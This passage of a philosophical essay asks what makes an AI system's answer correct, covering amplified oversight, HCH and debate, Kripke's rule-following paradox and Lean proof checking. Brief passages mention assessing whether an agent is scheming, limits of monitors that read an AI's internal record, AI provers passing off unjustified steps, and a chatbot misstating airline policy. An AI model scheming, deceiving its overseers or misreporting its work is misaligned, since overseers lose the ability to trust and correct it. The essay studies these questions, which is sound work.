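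The wording doesn't quite support reading this as a definition of correctness. A person who reflects on the correct decision is presumably looking for something that is already correct, and even their best feedback might be wrong. Shah and colleagues discuss a case in which someone asks an AI system to design a new chemical compound that turns out to be unexpectedly destructive. If the system didn't know about the danger, a person who understood all of its reasons wouldn't know either, and might well approve the design. They classify this as a mistake, not as misalignment, because the harm doesn't come from anything the system knew or wanted. A person could therefore approve a false answer even if amplified oversight met all their requirements for it.

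### The contract and the safety assessment

The view is most plausible for contracts. Shah and colleagues imagine a contract several thousand pages long and a second AI system trained to find flaws in it. The system picks out a few lines, and a person quickly judges whether those lines are flawed, given what the people who requested the contract wanted. Since the contract exists to serve those people, it is hard to see how it could be right if they would reject it after understanding every line.

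The person rating an AI's answer may not be the person whose judgment makes it correct. If a rater misreads what a client wanted, the client's view should prevail. But the client can't decide how a court will read a comma. If the client and the rater both approve a clause and the court later reads it against them, their approval was just a poor prediction of the ruling. Even if the court's judgment makes the answer correct, the rater's judgment is only evidence of that. A view that defines correctness by human judgment must therefore specify whose judgment counts on which question.

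The safety assessment is harder for the view. Whether a new agent is scheming depends on the agent, so a thousand well-informed people could conclude that it isn't and all be wrong. But there may be no separate fact that makes a probability estimate such as 3% correct. The best candidate for the correct estimate may be the one that careful people would reach after taking in all the evidence. Human judgment would then determine which estimate is correct, but it would only be evidence about whether the agent is scheming.

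The people's own habits of thought can still introduce errors. Researchers, for example, tend to be hopeful about new safety schemes. If each small verdict in the tree is slightly too favorable, the full procedure's answer will be too favorable as well, and a perfect debate will reproduce that answer.

The evidence about scheming also consists of many weak indications, while a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence, with a level of confidence for each part, and the other could attack any part. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine simply, as in addition, but they aren't sure it works in general. For example, results from honesty tests can't simply be added to readings of the agent's internals, because the same hidden flaw could distort both.

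### Which people, and how much help

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing about what is good or bad, even at reflective equilibrium. If a Norwegian lawyer and a Texan lawyer would still disagree about a fair severance clause after a thousand years of thought, there are two assisted human judgments, and anyone who holds this view has to choose between them.

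The oracle model doesn't help here. When verdicts vary at random, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the procedure to output 1 with probability above 2/3 if the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 if it is no. The model therefore excludes questions on which the procedure would split evenly. Taking the majority answer, as *How to Avoid Debate* suggests, works when a few eccentric lawyers disagree with the rest, but not when one whole profession reads a clause differently from another.

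One reply is that correctness may be local. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a trust game, in which an investor hands money to a trustee who then decides how much to return. Returning at least half may be correct in one community but not in another. Even within a community, people may give different answers when asked what the trustee *should* return and what most trustees *do* return. So a developer has to choose the question as well as the people who answer it. This approach is reasonable for questions about fair dealing, but it does not work for deciding whether an agent is scheming, because that does not depend on who judges it.

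The paper's other, more practical suggestion is that when an answer depends on a disagreement between people, an AI system could say so, and then take an action that is acceptable either way or wait for further discussion. For a safety assessment, waiting would mean not releasing the agent yet.

Deciding how much help to give is as hard as choosing the people. Too little help leaves in place the biases that made direct answers unreliable, while too much makes it unclear whose judgment it is. The paper quotes the economist Robert Sugden's warning against imagining a perfectly rational being trapped inside an error-prone human shell. If no such being exists, removing the errors doesn't reveal what a person really thinks. Someone has to decide which habits of thought count as errors, and different decisions could produce different ideal judges. The paper also expresses doubt that reflective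 equilibrium is well defined for actual people.

HCH avoids some of this vagueness, since its designer can specify the person, the time allowed for each question and the number of levels. But these choices look arbitrary. If Hugh's nine-level tree would approve a contract and his ten-level tree would reject it, the view gives no reason to treat either verdict as correct. A defender could hope that the answers stop changing as the tree grows, and take the final answer as correct, but no one has shown that this happens.

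### Whether small judgments add up to understanding

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers notes in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word of the language. The HCH tree may be in a similar position. Suppose each person in it works for one day, long enough to learn some algebra but not calculus, and the tree has to assess a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. The people could do the calculations by following written instructions. But none of them would understand what the method does, so however sensible and decent they were, none of them could object if it were dangerous.

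People also know things they cannot put into words. An experienced lawyer may feel that a contract is lopsided before finding the clause that makes it so, and may need to see the whole deal to have that feeling. If a hundred lawyers each see only one clause, perhaps none of them will have it. This loss matters more if the tree's answer defines correctness, because the experienced lawyer must then be wrong whenever the two disagree. If the tree is only a source of evidence, people can compare its answer with the lawyer's and conclude that the tree missed something.

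Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei reply that amplification only requires ten assistants working together to do slightly better than one working alone, because even a 10% improvement is enough for the next round of training to build on. Companies and universities improve on individuals by more than that, despite office politics that copies of an assistant would not have. The trained assistant also doesn't have to copy the way the person split up the question, so it may learn to consider a problem as a whole. These points make amplification more promising as a training method, but they don't show that the tree's own answer is the right standard, particularly if the assistant learns to see something that the tree would have missed.

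In the discussion under his post on HCH, Christiano considered a tree of people ten levels deep, in which each person has one day to think and can ask ten questions of the level below. That amounts to about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. He guessed that such a tree could start with no knowledge of calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, at least if people could pass along references to earlier work, but he added that most people were less optimistic. A commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

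The case that small judgments are enough is stronger for strict logic. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to one step about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either can still see that the conclusion follows from the premises, just as anyone can see that if all blips are blops and this is a blip, it is a blop. But Irving and colleagues also note that people constantly reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to steps like this.

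The experimental evidence is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The method flagged some invalid arguments, but verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Better training or clearer questions might improve this. For now, the results are a reason to doubt that the full procedure, carried out by real people, should define the correct answer.

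### Whether the definition is circular

Defining the correct answer as the one that people would judge correct is circular, because the definition itself uses the word "correct". If "Is this clause sound?" only means "Would I call this clause sound after reflection?", the person at the top of the tree has nothing to reflect on.

The comparison with a film festival jury shows how to avoid the circle. The jury's votes decide which film wins, but jurors think about the acting and the script, not about how the jury will vote. Similarly, the people in the tree can think about the client's wishes and past court rulings, while the definition describes their verdict from outside. But they then treat soundness as something they could get wrong, so accepting the definition means rejecting their own understanding of what they are doing. That is harmless for a prize, because the festival's rules give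 the jury the power to award it, but no rule gives a tree of lawyers the power to make a clause sound.

A second circularity is harder to remove. The ideal judge has "all the knowledge in the world", but knowledge has to be true, and giving the judge falsehoods wouldn't count as help. So the definition relies on a standard of truth that doesn't come from the judge, and it cannot explain what makes those facts correct. A defender could instead say that the judge has all the evidence anyone has collected, but then evidence that everyone has misread can mislead the judge too.

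HCH has a technical version of the problem. The machine's answers have to match the answers Hugh gives when he uses the machine. If Hugh just passes each question to the machine and repeats its answer, any set of answers meets this condition, including nonsense. A commenter on Christiano's post raised the more sinister possibility of an answer so persuasive that every copy of Hugh who reads it gives the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined if the chain of questions can go on forever, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions.

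The usual remedy is to build the tree from the bottom up. Let H₀ be Hugh answering alone, H₁ be Hugh with access to H₀, and Hₙ be Hugh with access to Hₙ₋₁. Each level depends only on the one below it, so there is exactly one answer at each level for a given Hugh. This removes the circularity, although one still has to choose n. A persuasive falsehood can still appear somewhere in a finite tree and be passed up to higher levels, but it no longer counts as a solution merely because it reproduces itself.

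### Why human judgment should have this authority

Even a non-circular definition needs a reason to prefer human judgment to that of a well-informed AI system, or to a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. For values, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* offers a practical reason. Philosophers dispute whether some actions are good regardless of what anyone thinks, but either way, developers can't yet use that kind of goodness as a training target, while they can use human opinions.

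*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious argument, which starts from a monitor that reads an AI system's complete internal record to certify that the system still serves its goal. If two situations produce the same record, but the system has departed from its goal in only one of them, the monitor must give the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Information from outside would help, and the paper calls the point where it enters an anchor. It concludes that for AI systems that serve human purposes, human judgment is an "ineliminable" requirement for authorizing and revising the goals and standards.

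The step about identical records is sound, but it doesn't show that the outside information has to come from a person. In Li and colleagues' example, a reader cannot tell from a paper's bibliography whether a cited work exists, and has to search the literature. A program can do that search. Li and colleagues accept this, and let sensors, databases and automated checks serve as anchors once people have validated them. They also draw on results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing about mathematical systems that cannot prove their own consistency. One can repeatedly strengthen such a system by adding its consistency as a new axiom, but no program can always tell which ways of continuing are valid. This limits what programs can do, but it doesn't show that people can always tell.

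So people's special role comes mainly from the assumption that the system exists to serve human purposes. That is a good assumption for a contract, but it supports a narrower claim than the view needs. A client can decide what the contract is for, but not whether a clause achieves that purpose, just as an author can't make a cited work exist by citing it.

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that they could apply for a discount after flying, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. The airline had the authority to decide its fare policy, but that authority didn't make the chatbot's report of the policy true. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument. Li and colleagues take the case to show that an institution has to answer for the standards its systems state.

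Authority over a purpose also has a limit. Suppose the client asked for a contract that lets either side leave "in an emergency", and a dispute arises over an event nobody foresaw, such as a week-long failure of the payment system. The client can now say whether that is an emergency, but it isn't obvious whether they are reporting what they meant all along or deciding it for the first time.

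## Kripke on rules, correctness and communal agreement

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke argued that the doubt about what the client meant by "an emergency" applies to every word, even "plus". If nothing about a person determines which answers fit what they meant, it is unclear how any of their answers could be correct or incorrect. The third view, on which talk of correctness rests on agreement in a community, comes from Kripke's solution to this problem.

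The book is about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, particularly a paradox in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The paradox is that a rule cannot determine what to do, because any action fits the rule under some interpretation. Kripke warned that he was giving the argument as it had struck him, and that Wittgenstein might not approve of his wording. Commentators therefore often credit the argument to "Kripke's Wittgenstein", or "Kripkenstein".

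### Plus and quus

Suppose Jones learned to add as a child and has done thousands of sums since, but has never added a number as large as 57. (The number 57 is arbitrary, but everyone has some limit, because nobody does infinitely many sums.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She works it out, checks it and answers 125.

A sceptic, who is Kripke's invention, tells her that she should have answered 5. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but suggests that Jones has never used "plus" to mean addition. She has used it to mean quus, which Kripke writes with a circled plus sign and defines as follows:

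x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10, and they match on every other sum Jones has done. They differ on 68 and 57. If she always meant quus by "plus" and wants to go on using the word as before, she ought to answer 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways for 125 to be correct. It is correct as arithmetic if it is the sum of the two numbers, which nobody disputes. It is correct as a use of the word "plus" only if Jones means addition by "plus", which the sceptic questions.

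Kripke calls the suggestion wild and has no doubt that it is false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic asks Jones to name it. She may look anywhere, and she is assumed to remember perfectly everything she has ever done, thought or felt. The fact she cites must make it true that she meant plus and not quus. It must also show why she ought to answer 125 now, so that her answer is more than a guess. If she cannot find such a fact even with perfect recall, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one.

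The sceptic starts with the past because anyone who raises the doubt must use words, and so must take their present meaning for granted. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, explains how the doubt then spreads to the present. With perfect recall, Jones will know tomorrow whatever is true of her mind and behavior today. If she can't find anything then that made today's "plus" mean addition, nothing makes it mean addition today either. The doubt also extends to other people and other words. "Green" might mean "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green before a certain date and blue after it.

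Most commentators take this to be an argument about what facts there are, not about what people can know. On this reading, better memory or more careful arithmetic wouldn't help Jones, since the sceptic has already granted her both. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees with most commentators. The November 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) adds a 2024 defence of Ginsborg's reading and a reply by Alexander Miller.

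### Instructions, images and simplicity

The sceptic's challenge still applies if Jones replies that people learn addition as a method, not from a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles and y marbles, pushes the two heaps together and counts the result. But by "count" she may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. She has never counted heaps like that either. If she explains "count" with a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too.

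Remembering a sweeping thought about what she meant doesn't help her. Wright imagines someone who once thought, "By 'green' I certainly don't mean anything that requires an object to change color on some date." The sceptic can reply that "color" itself may have had a deviant meaning, on which grue things keep the same "color." Wright adds that people feel sure of what they mean by "green" whether or not they happen to have had such a thought.

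A picture in Jones's mind, such as two heaps of marbles coming together, would not establish that she means plus, because she would have to apply it to new cases and could do so in quus-like ways. A special feeling of meaning plus, as distinctive as a headache, would not establish it either. Kripke answers that such a feeling might accompany every use of "plus" but could not determine what she should say about 68 and 57, and Wright considers this answer decisive. Jones would also have to remember which meaning the feeling went with, and that is what is in dispute.

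Scientists often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data, and plus looks simpler than quus. Kripke replies that simplicity can help people choose between two claims about a fact, but it can't provide the fact. Wright objects that this reply assumes there is no fact, which is what the sceptic's argument is supposed to establish, so the sceptic can't use that claim to rule out an appeal to simplicity. Wright still finds the appeal unconvincing, because Jones simply knows that she meant 125, and people don't work out what they mean by looking for the best explanation of their past behavior.

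The philosopher David Lewis gave simplicity a different role. In 1983 he proposed that some meanings are more natural than others, and that this partly determines what a person means, rather than being a clue to it. Adding is more natural than "quadding" because it continues in the same way when the numbers get big. Paul Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both a physical property like electric charge and a mathematical function.

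James Shaw has since offered a version of the appeal to simplicity that needs less metaphysics. In a 2023 book, covered in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Jones means addition because addition is the most regular and uniform way, in the everyday sense of "regular", to continue from the answers she clearly got right. The sceptic will ask what "regular" means. Shaw could answer that addition is the more regular continuation whatever Jones means by that word, since his proposal doesn't depend on her having any thoughts about regularity. His version is probably the best one, but it still doesn't explain how Jones knows what she means without comparing the alternatives.

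### Why dispositions do not settle the question

A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, Jones may mean addition by "plus" because of the answers she would give if asked. Last year she would have answered 125 to 68 + 57, even though nobody asked her. On this theory, she means whichever function matches the answers she is disposed to give.

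But her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to answer with their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus to agree with plus on every pair of numbers she could handle and give 5 for the rest, so that everything she would ever say fits both functions. Yet if someone means plus, there are infinitely many truths about how they ought to apply the sign, as Boghossian notes in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989).

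Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are infinite in a sense too. A fragile glass would break on a planet near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Perhaps Jones would likewise give the sum of two enormous numbers if she could keep repeating the procedures she uses on small ones. But talk of the "procedures she uses" assumes that she is following one rule and not another. Boghossian adds that the glass near Alpha Centauri would be the same sort of glass, while Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion. Kripke himself replied that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would say, since she might go insane or start quadding.

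People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We would naturally say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, as the theory claims, then he means a different function, one that gives 28 for 19 and 19, and his answer is correct.

Defenders usually respond by counting only the answers people give in good conditions. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed that Jones means addition if she stably answers with the sum when she is clearheaded (not drunk, exhausted or drugged). "Stably" means that as she answers more questions, the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she could meet this condition while meaning some quus-like function and repeatedly miscalculating it. Adding the condition that she means addition would exclude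 this case, but the theory would then assume what it was trying to explain.

Henry Jackman argued in 2024 that Kripke's objections work only against theories that tie each meaning to one isolated disposition. A theory could instead consider all of a person's dispositions together. If Smith is also disposed to count out the marbles, find 38 and take back his first answer of 28, that looks like a reason to call 28 a mistake. This is a promising reply to the problem of error, but all of Smith's dispositions together are still finite.

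Kripke's deepest objection is that dispositions concern what a person *will* say, while meaning concerns what she *should* say. If Jones means addition, it follows that she should answer 125. It doesn't follow that she will, since she may be tired. Wright agrees that understanding a word is more like an ability than a disposition. It is the ability to fit one's use of the word to a requirement, and that differs from merely behaving in a way that the requirement happens to describe. (A falling stone fits the law of gravity without trying to.)

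Some philosophers, including Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, deny that meaning by itself determines what anyone should do. One could hold that meaning only makes answers correct or incorrect, and that people should give correct answers because they want to communicate or to get the shopping right. This weakens Kripke's last objection, but not the other two. Nearly everyone accepts that the meaning of "plus" has to make some answers correct and others incorrect, and finite, error-prone dispositions don't seem to do that in the right way.

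### Assertability conditions

If every candidate fails, there is no fact about whether Jones meant plus or quus. It seems to follow that no word means anything, which Kripke calls "insane and intolerable". This conclusion is also self-defeating, because if it were true, the sentence stating it would be meaningless.

A straight solution would find the fact that the sceptic missed. Kripke attributes a sceptical solution to Wittgenstein, which concedes that there is no such fact and argues that ordinary talk of meaning never needed one. Kripke compares this solution to David Hume's account of causation. As Wright explains the comparison, Hume holds that people who say one event made another happen are projecting an attitude onto the regularities they observe, rather than describing a further fact.

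In the solution, Kripke asks when people may say "Jones means addition by 'plus'" and what use saying it is to them, instead of asking what would make it true. A statement's assertability conditions are the circumstances in which a community allows people to make it.

Kripke describes a teacher whose pupil is learning to add. On small sums, the teacher expects the right answer nearly every time. A child who keeps saying 2 + 3 is 7 hasn't learned addition yet. On longer sums, the teacher tolerates mistakes that look like slips in the usual method, such as forgetting to carry. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 is too strange to be a slip. After enough good answers, the teacher says the child means addition by "plus" and begins to trust the child with new sums.

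The teacher does all this by checking whether the child's answers agree often enough with those the teacher is inclined to give, without finding a fact in the child's mind. Adults judge one another in the same way. Hossein Khani, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, quotes Kripke's remark that the practice depends "on agreement, and on checkability", meaning that one person can test whether another uses a word the same way. Jones may say that she means addition whenever she feels confident that she does, but other people may correct her.

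Wright describes the statement "If Jones means addition, she will answer 125" as a test for membership in the community of people who use the plus sign. If Jones answers 5 and stands by it, the community stops saying that she means addition.

The practice is useful because people rely on one another's answers. In an example of Wittgenstein's, a shopper hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts up to five, taking an apple for each number. A grocer who counted in some quus-like way could not be relied on for large orders. People who give bizarre answers and can't be corrected cannot take part in this kind of life. Kripke treats most people's agreement as a brute fact. If someone tried to explain it by saying that they have all grasped the same rule, the sceptic would ask which rule that was.

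### Why a person considered alone cannot go wrong

A Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on an island since birth might have his own word for green things, which he applies whenever he feels confident that it fits. If he applies it to a blue shell with equal confidence, nothing in his situation makes that use wrong. Wittgenstein remarks of a similar case that whatever seems right to the speaker is right, "and that only means that here we can't talk about 'right'."

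Once there are other people, they can object when Crusoe calls the shell green, so he can be wrong even when he is confident. For Kripke, this is already Wittgenstein's argument against a private language, one that only its speaker could understand. The conditions for saying that somebody means something involve other people, so those conditions don't apply to a language that others couldn't share.

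Kripke allows that a castaway like Robinson Crusoe can be said to follow rules, but he says that when we think of Crusoe this way, we are taking him into our community and applying our tests to him. On Kripke's view, we can't say that someone follows a rule if we consider them in isolation, even if they live among other people. This would be true of a Londoner whose answers we compared only with her own feelings of confidence.

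### Correctness is not majority opinion

Kripke warns against confusing Wittgenstein's view with the theory that the value of "plus" for two numbers, such as 68 and 57, is by definition the answer that nearly everyone in the community would give (p. 111). On that theory, meaning would again consist in a fact, namely what the community is disposed to say. This would be the dispositional theory applied to a community instead of one person, and at least some of the same objections would apply.

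Kripke makes the weaker claim that people work out new sums without asking permission, feel entitled to correct someone whose answer differs from their own, and seldom have to. It follows that if everyone agrees on an answer, nobody will feel justified in calling it wrong, but their agreement doesn't make it right. Similarly, a defendant may be innocent even if all twelve jurors are convinced of his guilt and none of them argues for acquittal.

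When Jones's answers agree with theirs, people may say that she means addition by "plus", which is a statement about her. But "68 + 57 = 125" is a statement about numbers, and people support it by doing the sum, not by asking whether others agree.

Even for the statement about Jones, agreement only gives people permission to say that she means addition. It doesn't constitute her meaning addition in the way that a festival jury's votes constitute winning the prize. Nor is it evidence of some further fact about what she means, since Kripke holds that there is no such fact. Readers easily miss this because the position is hard to state accurately. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, states that in a community "green" applies to an object if and only if others are inclined to apply it. That sounds like a definition of correct use, although the entry presents it as a condition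 for asserting something, and states elsewhere that shared inclinations don't constitute meaning.

Paul Horwich defends a theory close to the one Kripke rejects. He argues that a person means by a word whatever it means in their community, and that this depends on how people there are disposed to use it. To explain why Jones *should* say 125, Horwich adds general principles such as "one ought to believe the truth". If it is true that 68 + 57 = 125, then she ought to believe it, so the principle takes us from a plain fact to an "ought". This is a reasonable answer to Kripke's last objection to dispositions, but the other two objections still apply to communal dispositions and need answers.

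### Whether a community does better than one person

Blackburn argued in 1984 that a community has the same problems as Crusoe. Its dispositions are finite too, so everything its members would ever say fits both addition and a function that differs from it only for numbers too large for any of them to handle. Boghossian adds that communities are fallible, because people in the same position often make the same mistake. On a dark night, a whole village may mistake a cow for a horse, so if the village's dispositions fixed the meaning of "horse", the word would apply to some cows.

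These are good objections to the majority theory, but Kripke rejects that theory himself. As Hossein Khani notes, if there is no fact about what one person means, there is none about what a group means either. So the community's role is to provide people who can disagree with Jones, rather than to provide the missing fact.

The critics can then ask why those people have to be other people. Blackburn suggests that Crusoe could compare how he uses a mark today with how he used it last year, and find that one use is out of line. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker likewise hold that a practice must extend over many occasions but need not involve more than one person. Boghossian and Warren Goldfarb question whether assertability conditions have to mention a community. One could say, for instance, that Crusoe may claim to mean green when his judgments pass his own later checks.

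Kripke could reply that Crusoe's checks on himself rest only on his own confidence. If he feels surer today than he did last year, he will accept today's verdict. This reply has some force, since another person can keep disagreeing with him however sure he feels. But that only makes another person's disagreement more persistent than Crusoe's disagreement with his past self, and it is not obvious that the difference between being right and seeming right depends on persistence.

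A related objection is that agreement cannot separate what is right from what seems right to everyone. Wright had reached a similar result in earlier work on Wittgenstein. Members of a community can distinguish correct from incorrect uses in a "thinner" sense, because the group can correct the individual. But nothing can correct the group, so it is in no better position than the private speaker. John McDowell thought that this conceded too much. People usually assume that meaning something by a word commits them to using it in certain ways, whether or not others in their community agree. If they can go wrong only by disagreeing with the community, they have no such commitment.

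Kripke denies that whatever seems right to everyone is right, which partly explains how a whole community can be wrong. Villagers who all mistook a cow for a horse at night can look again in the morning and say they were wrong. But Kripke doesn't explain what made them wrong at the time, and his sceptical solution gives him no way to explain it.

### Whether the sceptical solution defeats itself

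Wright has a more damaging objection, which starts from the platitude that whether a statement is true depends on what it means and on how the world is. "Snow is white", for example, is true because of what the sentence means and because of the color of snow. If there are no facts about meaning, it seems that there can be no facts about which statements are true. The problem then affects every statement, not just "Jones means addition", and that includes the statement that there are no facts about meaning.

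The sceptic's argument applies equally to assertability conditions. Kripke relies on claims about when people may say "Jones means addition". But if the sceptic is right, nothing in people's past use or thoughts settles whether they have been following those conditions or quus-like ones that will change next year. Wright concludes that anyone who accepts the sceptic's argument has no hope of containing the damage.

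The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a sentence that isn't used to state a fact. If Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!", he uses the sentence correctly only if he plans to write a fugue. The sceptic can suggest a different rule, under which Glenn must plan a fugue if he speaks before a certain date and a novel if he speaks later. So even if talk of meaning doesn't state facts, something must still fix its correct use. Saying that such talk is always false but useful, as J. L. Mackie said of moral judgments, doesn't help either. Explaining its use would mean saying that people follow a rule about when to engage in it, but on this theory nobody follows any rules.

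Martin Kusch defended Kripke's Wittgenstein in a 2006 book. In Kusch's view, the sceptic attacks a philosophical picture of meaning on which a state of Jones's mind fixes every correct use in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kusch thinks such a state would have to guide and instruct Jones, and she would have to be able to cite it to justify both her answer and her way of reaching it. The sceptic shows that no state does all this. We can still say it is a fact that Jones means addition, as long as the word "fact" adds nothing to the plain statement that she means addition. If calling a statement true also adds nothing to it, Wright's platitude holds and is harmless.

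George Wilson also argued that Kripke's Wittgenstein can accept facts about meaning if he doesn't treat them as standards set in advance. On Wilson's account, what people mean by a word "gets settled only over the course of time", so the client with the unforeseen emergency would help settle what "emergency" means. Critics answer that this makes correctness too subjective, or that the sceptic's doubts also apply to Wilson's facts.

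Kusch's reading is the more persuasive defence, but it leaves Kripke with a problem. If it is a fact, even in a modest sense, that Jones means addition, she can cite that fact in reply to the sceptic, and Kripke would need a separate reason to reject it.

Hossein Khani raises a different worry, which is that people can train parrots to say "green" when they see green things, and to agree with one another in doing so. If speaking a language were only agreement in trained responses, it would be hard to say why the parrots aren't speaking. Hossein Khani thinks the greater complexity of human responses doesn't answer this, because a child begins as little more of a speaker than a young parrot, and we still have to explain how the child's noises come to have meaning. Kripke could reply that assertability conditions explain only when people may attribute meaning, not what it is, but he would then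 be dismissing the question of what meaning is.

### Meaning without reduction

Jones may reply that the fact about her past is that she meant plus. The sceptic rejects this answer because it uses the notion of meaning without explaining it in other terms. Many philosophers now think she was entitled to give it. On their view, called non-reductionism, facts about meaning are real and nothing more basic explains them.

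Kripke considers the idea briefly and calls it desperate. He finds it mysterious that a state of a finite mind could cover an infinite number of sums, and that Jones could know about it directly. Wright replies that ordinary intentions are like this. A landowner may intend to prosecute, at the earliest possible date, anyone who trespasses on the land. The intention covers any number of people and days, and the landowner knows what it is without inferring it. Wright accepts that someone should explain how such knowledge works. But as Boghossian says, the sceptic would have to prove that no explanation is possible, and has not done so. Colin McGinn adds that the lack of a theory of something is a poor reason to doubt that it exists.

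McDowell places the mistake earlier, in the assumption that understanding a rule requires interpreting it. If it did, each interpretation would need another, and the sceptic would win. But a walker who has learned to go by signposts sees the sign and goes left, without interpreting it first. McDowell agrees with Kripke that this takes training in a shared custom, but he thinks the people who share the custom are following rules from the start, not merely making noises that happen to match.

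In 2012 Boghossian raised a new problem for non-reductionism, though he was sympathetic to it. If following a rule means inferring from it what to do in the present case, and inference means following rules, then following any rule requires following another one first. In a 2024 book discussed in the revised Stanford entry, Miller replies that a trained person needs no inference between accepting a rule and applying it. On this view, it is a basic fact that Jones intends to use the plus sign for addition.

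Claudine Verheggen tries to say more about correctness without reducing it to something else. She argues that a person can have a language only if they have used words to communicate with someone else about a world they share, because they couldn't otherwise become aware that they might be mistaken. The two speakers don't have to mean the same things by their words. On this account, correctness requires other people, as Kripke thought, but their agreement doesn't determine what is correct.

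As a non-reductionist, Jones can say that 125 accords with what she meant, and would still do so if everyone around her said 5. She must also accept that nobody can explain this fact in simpler terms. That is a serious drawback only if meaning ought to have such an explanation, and Kripke gives little argument that it should.

### Whether Wittgenstein held the view

Baker and Hacker object to Kripke's argument as a reading of Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein thought throughout his life that philosophical scepticism was nonsense, so it would be odd if his main work accepted a sceptic's premises. They also deny that the argument is scepticism. An ordinary sceptic says that words have meanings but we can't be certain what they are, whereas Kripke's sceptic says that there are no meanings to be certain about, which Baker and Hacker call "conceptual nihilism".

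The text gives them some support. Immediately after stating the paradox, in section 201 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that it rests on a misunderstanding and that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation. McGinn and McDowell also rely on this passage. Kripke's defenders can say that he agrees there is a misunderstanding and locates it in the theory that facts about meaning must lie behind correct use. They can also point to section 202, where Wittgenstein concludes that following a rule is a practice and that nobody can follow one "privately".

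The critics probably have the better case about section 201, since Wittgenstein doesn't say there that the sceptic is right about the facts. But being right about the text doesn't help Jones with 68 + 57. Baker and Hacker regard the sceptic's conclusion as so absurd that the argument must contain a mistake. Kripke also thought it was absurd, but they disagree about which step of the argument to give up.

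## The view that passing a checking procedure is enough

One response to Kripke's sceptic is that even if nothing in Jones's mind makes 125 the right answer, people could build a device that accepts or rejects answers, and agree to call an answer correct when the device accepts it. Kripke considered this response and objected that a real machine is as finite as Jones and can break down, and that whether an output is a malfunction depends on what the designer meant the machine to do.

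That may not trouble someone who only has to decide whether to accept an AI system's answer. A check that anyone can run with the same result is useful however philosophers interpret it. The fourth view goes further and holds that an answer is correct if it passes a suitable check. The strongest case for this view is mathematics, where a machine can now certify a proof that nobody has read.

### How a machine checks a proof

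A proof written for people leaves out steps its readers can fill in. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a program has to supply every step, however trivial, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains. Formal proofs therefore tend to be much longer than the originals. The ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor. A commenter on theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) put it at around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines.

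Lean accepts or rejects a proof using a small program called the kernel, which works largely by matching. Suppose earlier lines have established that if a number is even then its square is even, and that n is even. The next line concludes that the square of n is even. The kernel checks that the statement about n matches the condition in the "if" statement, and allows the conclusion. If the earlier line had established that n is odd, the kernel would reject the step and the whole proof with it. Every line has to follow from axioms, definitions and earlier lines by one of a short list of rules.

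This process doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why they expected it to work. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) rely on this in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, where AI systems write proofs about cryptographic software. The AI can guess or present unjustified steps as sound, but the kernel rejects any proof with a gap.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of Valiant's 1979 conjecture, which computer scientists write as VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 matrix, each is a sum of more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have long had a shortcut for calculating the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

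OpenAI and Anthropic both published Lean versions of their proofs, and according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's version passed three independently written checkers. Yet NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

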